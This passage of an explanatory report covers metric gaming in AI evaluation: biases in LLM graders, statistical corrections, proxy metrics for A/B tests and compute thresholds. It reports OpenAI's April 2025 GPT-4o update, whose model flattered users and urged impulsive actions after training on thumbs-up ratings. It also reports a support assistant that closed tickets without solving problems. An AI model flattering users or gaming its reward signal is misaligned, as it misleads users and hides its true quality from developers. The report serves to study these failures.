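Other institutions can also turn a monitoring measure into a metric. Psychiatrists developed diagnostic criteria to guide treatment, but American insurers use diagnoses to decide what to pay for. Manheim describes an insurer that covers treatment for panic disorder but not for generalised anxiety disorder. A clinician whose patient has generalised anxiety disorder and can't otherwise afford care may be tempted to record panic disorder instead, which would make the records a worse guide to patients' illnesses.

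### Using no metric at all

Manheim's test for dropping a metric is whether the value of the better incentives it creates is smaller than the harm from the perverse ones. He would also drop a metric if measuring the outcome costs more than the improvement is worth. Together, these conditions mean that a metric is worth having only if:

gain from better incentives > harm from perverse incentives + cost of measurement

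The support company's original ticket count fails this test, because the version of the assistant that closed more tickets solved fewer problems. If closed tickets were the only metric, the company would have done better not to set a target. It wouldn't know this without asking customers. It could set the target in only some regions, then phone a small sample of customers in every region to compare the results.

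Rewards can also attract people who are less suited to the work, or discourage those who already care about it. Manheim cites studies by Rasul and colleagues that found civil servants worked more effectively when they had more autonomy. This evidence applies more to a supplier's employees than to the model they build.

Manheim accepts the saying that what isn't measured isn't managed, and says that nobody should lightly choose to manage without a metric. Without one, the support company would have to rely on complaints and on staff who read conversations, so it would notice a gradual decline later and find it harder to justify replacing a supplier. Even so, he thinks that introducing a mediocre metric too early is often far worse than waiting. His argument is most convincing when the metric would carry large rewards, because people who benefit from it will resist its removal.

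Developers can train a model to imitate good examples instead of optimising a reward. In two of Carey's three games, imitation did better than maximising the flawed metric. But a model trained by imitation is unlikely to outperform the people who supplied the examples, and developers often use a reward because they want a model that does.

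## Human and model judgement as a metric

Staff who read a support assistant's conversations can notice faults that they would miss by counting, such as an explanation so muddled that the customer has to ask again. A designer can turn such judgements into a metric by having people or another AI model score the answers. Manheim calls these soft metrics. He gives the example of programmers, where it is easier to count lines of code than to judge their quality. Colleagues who rate each other's work won't reward someone for writing sloppy code quickly.

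AI developers have the same difficulty with open-ended questions. If a user asks for help wording a complaint, many answers are good, so a program can't grade the model's answer by comparing it with a stored one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) calls it extremely challenging to write rules for grading such answers, and finds older scores based on similarity to a reference text ineffective.

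### Four forms of judgement

| Form | Cost | Speed | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings, such as a thumbs-up | Almost nothing per rating | Immediate, once the system has users | Towards agreement and flattery |
| Expert grading | High | Slow | Depends on which experts take part |
| Pairwise votes, where people choose the better of two answers | High, because it takes many votes | Slow for a new model | Towards surface features such as length and style |
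| Language models as graders | Low | Fast | Towards long answers, lists and the grader's own writing |

*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, treats human evaluation as the best way to assess open-ended work, but warns that another panel would produce different numbers. Adding a newer model would require bringing back the same experts or repeating the whole study. Pairwise votes don't need an absolute scale, but comparing every pair takes 45 match-ups for 10 models and 4,950 for 100. Developers can also publish only their best results, as some did on Chatbot Arena.

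Model graders are popular because they are cheap enough to run continuously. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers use the graders' verdicts to compare models, reward them in training and filter training data, so a single bias can affect all three. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several systematic errors, including sensitivity to the wording of the grader's instructions and to the order of the answers. Randomising the order balances out the order effect, but most of the other errors are harder to correct.

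Model graders also tend to favour their own answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mistral Large won 32.7% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model when GPT-4 was the grader, and 45.5% when Mistral Large graded itself. Some of that rise reflects leniency, since Mistral Large also gave the other models higher scores than GPT-4 did. It still ranked itself below GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and all three graders ranked the five models in the same order.

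### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

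The weight given to user ratings can determine whether an honest or a flattering answer scores higher. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan. The primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 4 and 9. If user ratings have a weight of 20%, the honest answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4.

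The new model's results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who chat with each model before launch said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

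The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because the two measured much the same thing. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that has learned to win approval will do well on them. The experts' unease was vaguer, but it was a more independent check because their opinions were not the new training signal.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the harm, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It then promised to:

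- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good
- give more weight to experts' hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some models before release.

OpenAI's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company's account is good evidence of what its tests missed, since it had little reason to invent embarrassing details. It is weaker evidence of the cause, because OpenAI published no figures for how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

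### Removing the effect of length

The AlpacaEval leaderboard uses a GPT-4 model to compare each system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the system's score is its win rate. Dubois and colleagues showed that answer length could easily change this score. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when they told it to be as detailed as possible.

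To remove this effect, they used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result:

chance of winning = logistic(model + length + question)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The model term represents how good the system is in general, and the question term allows for some questions being harder than others. The length term is:

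φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

The tanh function levels off, so going from slightly longer to much longer has a limited effect. The fitted φ is large if the system wins more often on questions where its answers are longer than the baseline's. To get the controlled score, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the chance of winning. For example, if the model term is 0.2, the length term 0.4 and the question term 0, the chance of winning falls from 65% to 55%.

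With this control, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). Many commercial models with short answers moved up the leaderboard, and several open models with long answers moved down. This may be because some developers had exploited the grader's bias towards long answers, but it doesn't prove that they did. The same method can control for style if the regression includes features such as the number of lists.

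A control can itself be gamed. Dubois and colleagues edited a model's outputs to exploit the length correction, and the edited outputs scored 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. Penalising large values of φ reduced the length-controlled score to 12.2%, with almost no effect on entries that had not been manipulated.

The control also has a drawback. When longer answers win because they contain more information, the regression can attribute the wins to length, since its data include only which answers won and not why. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 three different instructions and compared the AlpacaEval scores with people's votes.

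| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate, human votes | Win rate, model grader | Win rate, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In all three cases, the control moved the score further from the human votes. People clearly preferred the answers in the last row, but their controlled score was no better than the baseline's. In another test, GPT-4 repeated its answer three times and the grader scored the result lower than the original, so the grader's scores depended partly on information and not only on length.

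These results are compatible with the better correlation that Dubois and colleagues found, because a length control can improve the ranking of many different models while giving a wrong estimate of how much one model gained from writing more. Human votes aren't a perfect standard either, because people may also overvalue length. A controlled score is the right choice for estimating which system would win if both wrote equally long answers, and an uncontrolled score is the right choice for estimating which answers the grader prefers as written.

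Hu and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This brought the model grader's win rates within about 1 percentage point of people's on average. Preference training made the answers of an open model, TÜLU 2 70B, about 45% longer. It raised the model's win rate by 8.3 points on the ordinary leaderboard and by 7.0 points with matched lengths, so most of the gain remained. But matching lengths can't penalise an answer for being far longer than the question needs, because the reference answer is just as long.

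### Rubrics and unreliable graders

A written rubric lists what graders should look for. For a support assistant, it might give two points for stating the refund policy correctly, one for answering every question and none for friendliness. This makes grades easier to explain and to dispute. However, graders who follow the rubric closely will overlook anything it omits, which loses part of the benefit of using judgement. A written standard also has little effect if nobody tests against it. For example, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

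Model graders still make errors after developers improve their prompts or train them to match human labels, according to evidence cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). The paper also cites a benchmark on which graders' accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how such errors distort a pass rate. Let θ be the true share of good answers, q₁ the share of good answers that the grader passes, and q₀ the share of bad answers that it fails. The grader's expected pass rate is then:

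q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

One of the paper's examples uses q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. A model with 50% good answers then gets a pass rate of 60%, while one with 90% gets 84%. The pass rate is too high for the weaker model and too low for the stronger one, so a 40-point difference shrinks to 24 points. Grading more answers would not change this, because the error is systematic.

### Correcting a grader with an expert sample

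A small sample of expert grades can correct the average. Suppose a model grader passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts also grade a random 200 of them. On those 200, the model passes 78% and the experts pass 68%, so the model seems to be 10 points too generous:

corrected rate = model's rate on all answers − (model's rate on the sample − experts' rate on the sample)

80% − (78% − 68%) = 70%

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for many kinds of estimate. Its 95% margin of error is approximately:

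1.96 × √(var(d)/n + var(f)/N)

Here f is the model's grade for an answer (1 for a pass and 0 for a fail), and d is the model's grade minus the experts' grade. N is the number of answers the model graded, and n is the number the experts graded.

The margin depends on how often the graders disagree. Suppose the model passed 28 answers that the experts failed, and failed 8 that they passed. The difference is 20 answers, or 10% of the sample, as required. The variance of d is 36/200 − 0.1² = 0.17, and the variance of f is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

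| Answers graded by experts | Answers graded by the model | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | ±6.5 points |
| 200 | 10,000 | ±5.8 points |
| 200 | 1,000,000 | ±5.7 points |
| 800 | 10,000 | ±3.0 points |

The model's grades give a precise estimate of how often it passes an answer, but estimating how often it grades wrongly requires the experts' grades. Even a million model grades would therefore barely reduce the uncertainty in the correction, while four times as many expert grades would halve the margin. Without the correction, the result would have looked far more precise, at 80% with a margin of 0.8 points, but that range excludes the corrected estimate.

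In this example, the 10,000 model grades are worth only about 50 extra expert grades, because the model makes so many mistakes. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor grader makes the method less efficient but not invalid, as long as the grader is independent of the expert sample. A developer therefore shouldn't tune the grader's instructions on the 200 answers the experts graded. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the size of the expert sample in advance, and warns that counting model grades as expert grades leads to samples that are too small.

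Lee and colleagues prefer an older correction, which solves their equation for θ:

θ = (pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, the model passed 128 of the 136 answers that the experts passed and failed 36 of the 64 that they failed, so q₁ is 0.94 and q₀ is 0.56. The estimate is about 72%, with a margin of roughly 9 points, which is wider than the margin from the experts' grades alone. The method's advantage is that it still works if the new answers contain a different mix of good and bad ones, provided the model's two error rates stay the same.

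That condition can fail when a developer reuses one correction for several models. Suppose the grader passes 90% of good answers from both model A and model B, but B's mistakes are more persuasive, so the grader rejects 80% of A's bad answers and only 60% of B's. If 70% of A's answers and 65% of B's are good, the raw pass rates are 69% for A and 72.5% for B. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A gives 70% for A and 75% for B, which widens B's false lead from 3.5 to 5 percentage points.

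Fiedler found such a reversal on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. He measured a grader's quality as q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect grading. One grader, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on answers from one model but only 0.09 on answers from the other. He recommends reporting this figure separately for each model before trusting a shared correction. That requires buying expert grades for every model, at least at first, which reduces the saving.

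Correcting the grader's average score also does not improve training. Subtracting 10 points from every answer's reward does not change which answers score highest, so the model still learns to produce whatever the grader overrates. The grader's error may grow as the model learns this, and the developer will need a new expert sample.

### Whether judgement resists gaming

Manheim suggests that human judgement may reduce manipulation, especially when combined with quantitative measures. A person can notice a fault that nobody anticipated, as OpenAI's testers partly did, whereas a count includes only what its designer decided to count.

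But people also reward things that merely look like quality. Manheim warns that employees who depend on each other's ratings may suck up to their colleagues or try to appear productive, and may turn on each other if one person's gain is another's loss. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people reward agreement more consistently than correction. They add that raters without the relevant expertise rely on fluency, confidence and length, so hiring dedicated raters doesn't solve the problem. Their paper is an opinion piece that relies on other researchers' experiments, but the GPT-4o episode fits its argument.

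Kazeev and Phan would rather judge advice by its results, for example by whether a business plan worked. They admit this is flawed too, because a model could learn to tell useful lies, such as overstating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. They would therefore make honesty a constraint that no good outcome could outweigh.

Judgement seems hardest to game when the judges can check the facts and their grades aren't used for training. The thumbs ratings met neither condition, because users often can't tell whether advice is sound when they rate it, and the model was learning from their ratings. A support company could pay a few experts to read a random sample of conversations, purely for monitoring, and let them delay a release. It should also ask them to point to specific conversations, since a supplier can't respond to a complaint that its model feels slightly off.

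## Quick metrics for slow outcomes

Expert graders can tell a support company whether its assistant answered correctly, but not whether the customer will still be satisfied in a year. By the time the company finds out, it may have replaced the assistant several times. Teams in this position rely on short-term proxies, which they can measure within days or weeks, and hope these will predict the slow outcome.

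They usually measure a proxy in an A/B test, which gives a new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. The difference between the groups' averages is the estimated effect of the new version.

Besides taking a long time to measure, slow outcomes often change very little. Suppose 90% of customers renew their contracts, and a better assistant would raise this to 90.1%. At the usual 5% significance level, a test would need about 1.4 million customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the same assistant raised the share of customers who report a solved problem from 60% to 62%, about 9,400 customers per group would be enough.

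### Sensitivity and directional agreement

A proxy needs sensitivity, which is the chance that a test detects a real change in it. It also needs directional agreement, meaning that it moves the same way as the long-term outcome.

Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, estimated metrics' sensitivity and directional agreement from past tests of a large recommendation system. They measured sensitivity as the share of tests in which a metric changed significantly. They measured directional agreement as the correlation, across tests, between the short-term effect on the metric and the long-term effect on daily active users, the company's main metric.

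In a comparison of 70 metrics over more than 300 tests, the more sensitive metrics tended to agree less with the long-term outcome. The short-term count of daily active users had the highest correlation with that outcome and the lowest sensitivity.

A likely reason is that sensitive metrics measure behaviour close to the change. If a company redesigns a button, clicks on it change immediately, but people click for many reasons unrelated to lasting satisfaction. One button hardly affects whether they are still customers in a year, because that also depends on prices, competitors and much else. The conflict is only a tendency, and some metrics are neither sensitive nor good at tracking long-term outcomes.

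### Why the best proxy depends on the size of the test

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two properties in one number. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect. The measured effect is the proxy's true effect P plus random noise with variance v. Because the noise has nothing to do with the long-term effect N, it leaves the covariance unchanged and only increases the spread:

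quality = cov(N, P) / √(var(N) × (var(P) + v)) = c / √(1 + v/var(P))

Here c is the correlation between the two true effects, and v/var(P) is the ratio of the noise variance in one test to the variance of the proxy's true effect across tests. The noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of users in the test.

Suppose proxy A has c = 0.9 and a noise ratio of 8, while proxy B has c = 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.25. The table shows each proxy's quality and how often its result would have the same sign as the true effect. The percentages assume that true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

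| Users in the test | Quality of A | Quality of B | A points the right way | B points the right way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 0.30 | 0.45 | 60% | 65% |
| 16 times as many | 0.73 | 0.50 | 76% | 67% |
| No limit | 0.90 | 0.50 | 86% | 67% |

Proxy B is better in the small test and proxy A in the large one. They are equally good when the test has about 3.2 times the original number of users. More data barely helps B because most of its errors come from measuring the wrong thing. It would still indicate the wrong direction a third of the time, however large the test was. A company therefore can't use the same proxy for every test.

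Tripuraneni and colleagues applied this to 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, combining three proxies with weights that depended on the size of each test. They scored each method by counting the tests in which proxy and outcome both moved significantly in the same direction, then subtracting those in which they moved in opposite directions. On a scale up to 1, their combination scored 0.67, compared with 0.61 for an earlier method with fixed weights, and the two were almost equally sensitive. The best single proxy also scored 0.61 but was only a third as sensitive.

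The improvement over fixed weights is modest. The method also assumes that the next test resembles the past ones, so it could mislead a team that tries something new.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off curve

Zito and colleagues let the team choose the balance between sensitivity and agreement with the long-term outcome. They combine several metrics into a weighted average, and for each level of sensitivity a computer finds the weights that make the average agree best with that outcome. The results form a curve called the Pareto front, on which a team can gain sensitivity only by giving up some agreement. Most of the weight is on the short-term version of the main metric near one end of the curve, and on metrics that respond quickly to small changes near the other.

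They chose one proxy from the curve and tried it on more than 500 tests from the following six months. It was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term version of the main metric, and they report that their proxies are generally 6 to 10 times as sensitive. When the long-term metric changed significantly, the proxy did too in 72% of cases, compared with about 40% for the short-term version. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction in these tests, and such conflicts occurred in fewer than 1% of tests in their other analyses.

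These results are impressive, but the tests used to build the proxy lasted only 30 days, and the "long-term" outcome was the average over the last seven. The proxy could therefore predict that final week well without being a good predictor of the following year.

Zito and colleagues also advise teams to try a larger test, a longer test, or a test of only the users whom the change affects before they build a proxy. Any of these may let a team measure the main metric directly.

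### Blending the proxy with the outcome

Some companies can observe the main metric by the end of a test, but only imprecisely. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes using both:

blended effect = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the main metric

The best value of a, between 0 and 1, falls as the test gets larger. Chou calculated it for a series of Netflix tests in which the main metric was plays and the proxy was clicks. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays, but less closely tied to long-term engagement.

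| Users in each group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

Relying on a proxy alone becomes riskier as tests get larger. Suppose a more eye-catching picture raises clicks by 1% but has no effect on plays. In a small test with a standard error of 1 percentage point, the increase in clicks would pass a one-sided 5% significance test about 26% of the time. With 16 times as many users, the standard error falls to 0.25 points and the increase would pass about 99% of the time, so a company judging by clicks would almost certainly adopt a change that doesn't increase plays. If it judged by plays, the risk would be 5% at either test size.

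Chou estimates that the blend would have produced better decisions than either metric alone at every test size in the Netflix data. Clicks alone would have beaten plays alone, even with 25 million users per group. These estimates come from a statistical model fitted to 15 tests with 50 versions, not from a trial in which Netflix used the competing rules.

A company with a good proxy can divide its users among many small tests and try more ideas than it could with a poor proxy, which calls for fewer, larger tests.

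### Predicting the outcome with a surrogate index

A company that can't observe the slow outcome during a test can try to predict it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures, called surrogates, into one prediction. They proceed in three steps:

1. In older records that include the slow outcome, fit a formula that predicts it from the surrogates and people's background characteristics.
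2. Run the experiment and record the surrogates in both groups.
3. Use the formula to predict everyone's outcome, and compare the groups' average predictions.

Suppose a support company's records show that customers are 20 percentage points more likely to renew if the assistant solved their first problem, and 10 points less likely if they had to complain again. A new assistant raises the share of solved problems by 5 points and cuts repeat complaints by 4 points. If the two influences simply add up, the predicted gain in renewals is:

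0.05 × 20 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.4 percentage points

The data set the weights here, so the managers don't have to argue about whether solved problems matter more than repeat complaints.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. A randomised trial had followed participants for nine years and found that the programme raised their average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points. Athey's team hid the later results, built an index from the records of three other Californian sites, and checked how much early data the index needed to estimate the nine-year effect.

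| Quarters of data used | Estimate if the average effect so far continued | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the true answer, while the simple estimate was nearly twice as high. The programme's effect was large at first but later faded, and an estimate that projects early gains forward can't account for that.

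The test was demanding because the sites differed considerably, but it was done in hindsight. With only one quarter of data, the index missed most of the effect, and nobody could have known then that six quarters would be enough. The first six quarters also make up a sixth of the nine-year average, so the index already included part of the outcome it was meant to predict. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme, for future researchers to reuse.

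### When a surrogate index fails

The method's key assumption, known as surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the slow outcome only through the surrogates. Athey and colleagues mention smaller school classes as a case where this assumption can fail. Smaller classes may raise pupils' later earnings partly through qualities such as persistence, which standardised tests don't fully capture. If the gain were $300 a year through test scores and $500 through persistence, an index built from test scores could miss most of the benefit.

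An index can also predict a benefit where there is none. Suppose a company learns from informative advertisements that clicks are often followed by purchases. It then runs a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks without making anyone want the product. The index predicts more sales, but sales don't rise. This error is a causal Goodhart effect. Adding time spent on the website to the index would probably reduce it, since people who feel tricked tend to leave.

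Even when the surrogates capture every route from the treatment to the outcome, an index built from them can be wrong if something else affects both the surrogates and the outcome. For example, people with more free time may watch more videos and also keep their subscriptions longer. An index trained on their records attributes some of the effect of free time to watching. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes make an index overestimate long-term effects. In the worst case, a change raises engagement but lowers retention, which is called the surrogate paradox.

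The surrogates must also predict the outcome in the same way in the older records and the experiment. Researchers can't check any of these conditions with only the older records and the short-term experiment, because neither shows the treatment and the slow outcome together. An index can therefore give a precise but wrong estimate, and its margin of error won't include this risk.

### What companies do now

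In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (August 2026) describe how online platforms handle these problems. They drafted a list of propositions from published evidence and their own experience, then revised it at a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. This makes the paper a good guide to informed opinion in the industry, but some of its claims rest on experience that outsiders can't check.

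Typical tests last between three days and three months. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year, and some run over 100,000. They care about results over quarters or years but usually extrapolate from short tests. At least seven platforms have run tests of a single feature for three months or longer.

The experts found it hard to improve on an "autosurrogate", the short-term version of the outcome, such as visits in the first week as a proxy for visits after six months. They also preferred simple proxies because managers want to know why a number moved. Autosurrogates work less well for rare events such as travel bookings, for new products, and where a company can raise revenue now in ways that drive customers away later.

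This preference seems to conflict with Zito and colleagues' finding that the short-term main metric missed most significant long-term changes. The difference may arise partly because the experts mostly asked whether short-term and long-term results led to the same decision, and a short-term metric that rarely moves will rarely contradict the long-term result.

Agreement between short-term and long-term results can be a weak standard for judging a quick metric. In a Netflix study, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared conclusions from 14 days of data with the effects measured on day 63 and found them about 95% consistent. But the paper also reports recall of 79% and 65%, so the short-term index missed 21% to 35% of the launches that the day-63 results would have justified. Agreement can be high despite these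 misses if most tests show no clear effect. For example, if 100 of 1,000 versions deserve a launch and the index misses 30 of them but makes no other mistakes, it is still right 97% of the time.

Most of the experts thought that effects rarely change sign over time, although their size often changes. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. The table shows some of the published exceptions.

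| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for a random group | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
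| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining searches | Users came back less often |

In all four cases, the lower-quality version had the better early figures. Engagement is a flawed proxy in general, but it seems especially unreliable for changes of this kind. Reversals were rare in past tests, but that is limited reassurance for a developer who trains a system to raise early engagement, because training may produce them more often than product teams do.

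Sigerson and colleagues note that chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they adjust a language model or its standing instructions. OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o fits this concern, because the company blamed the sycophancy partly on short-term feedback.

### Checking a proxy after the fact

The experts agreed that a company can't validate a surrogate index without some long-run experiments. A few can reveal a bad proxy, but learning the right weights takes many more.

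One way to test a proxy is a holdback, which means keeping a small random group of users on the old version after everyone else has moved on. Zito and colleagues recommend a cumulative holdback, which withholds every change the company launched because of the same proxy. If the proxy kept rising but the main metric is no better among other users than in the holdback group, the proxy has failed. This tests the launches together, so it doesn't identify which ones did harm. Users in the holdback group also miss any real improvements.

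A company can also backtest a decision rule, such as "launch if first-week visits rise significantly", by applying it to old tests whose long-run results are known. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) made a related check by waiting for 18 months of revenue data. It found that after the first month, a surrogate index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on the actual revenue. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat the company's existing policy.

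Chance can make a proxy look better than it is in these comparisons. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will have more clicks and more later visits, even if the new version did nothing. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that the noise in many of their proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome. One remedy is to split each test's users randomly into two halves, then compare the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the outcome in the other. This helps because the halves share the same true effects but not the same chance differences between groups.

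The available long-run experiments are also a biased sample, because teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large, especially if it is harmful. Teams therefore have less evidence about how well a proxy detects serious damage.

A proxy that passes these checks can still fail later if teams start to aim at it. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a platform where engagement on day 7 had predicted engagement on day 60. A team could raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the figure would then stop predicting day-60 engagement. Zito and colleagues' company refits its proxy every five to six months, but refitting can correct for this only once the company has long-term results from the new kind of change.

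## Where the desired properties conflict

A team that wants a quick metric often has to accept one that tracks the long-term outcome less closely, and an organiser who hides test questions makes the test harder for outsiders to check. For some pairs of desirable properties, a proof shows that no design can fully achieve both. Other pairs often conflict, but more money, better data or careful record-keeping can reduce the conflict. Designers who know which kind they face can avoid wasting effort on trying to eliminate a conflict that has been proven unavoidable.

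### Simplicity and validity in compute thresholds

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. They must, for example, test these models for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. Lawmakers needed a way to identify such models, but experts don't agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities. The Act therefore uses a simple proxy and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications).

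A company can estimate this figure before training begins. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model is trained on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, so the rule applies.

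In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this kind of rule because training compute is easy to quantify, correlates with capability, and is known before anyone can use the model. They recommend it only as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. The Act partly follows this logic. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk.

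*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

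If that rate continued, the computation needed to reach a given performance would halve three times in two years. A developer in 2026 could then match a 2024 model trained with 10^25 operations by using 1.25 × 10^24, and the 100-billion-parameter model just under the threshold would perform like one trained with about 7 × 10^25 operations in 2024. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, which adds nothing to the training total.

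The threshold also covers more models each year as companies spend more on training. Raising it would exempt models that are no longer exceptional, but it would also exempt small, efficient ones that may be dangerous. No single threshold can fix both problems, because compute has become a worse predictor of capability.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine their providers. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, without a new Act. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test complicates the rule slightly but spares small companies those duties.

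A simple metric can be valid, as counting wins is for judging a chess program. But simplicity and validity often conflict, because simple metrics usually track one cause of an outcome, and the other causes change. Compute thresholds are still defensible as an easy first filter, provided that a regulator checks the models near the threshold and updates it regularly.

### Coverage and stability in rankings

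A benchmark with many different tasks covers more of what people want from a model. But models that do well on one task may do badly on another, and the benchmark has to combine the results into one ranking. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters.

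Suppose a benchmark has five tasks and ranks models by their average place. Model A beats model B on three tasks, and B beats A on two. A's average place is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. A third developer then enters model C, which is worse than B on every task but better than A on the two tasks that A lost.

| Model | Places on tasks 1–3 | Places on tasks 4–5 | Average place before C | Average place after C |
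|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2 (3, 3 after C) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2 | – | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and nobody would choose C over B. This could not have happened if all five tasks had ranked A above B, because A would still have ranked above B on every task, whichever other systems were added. The ranking was vulnerable to an added system because the tasks disagreed, and a benchmark's creators add varied tasks to capture such disagreement.

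The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem is more than a fault of averaging places. His theorem concerns any rule that combines several rankings of at least three options into one. It shows that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The result is a consistent order, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
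- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the result.
- No single voter always decides the result.
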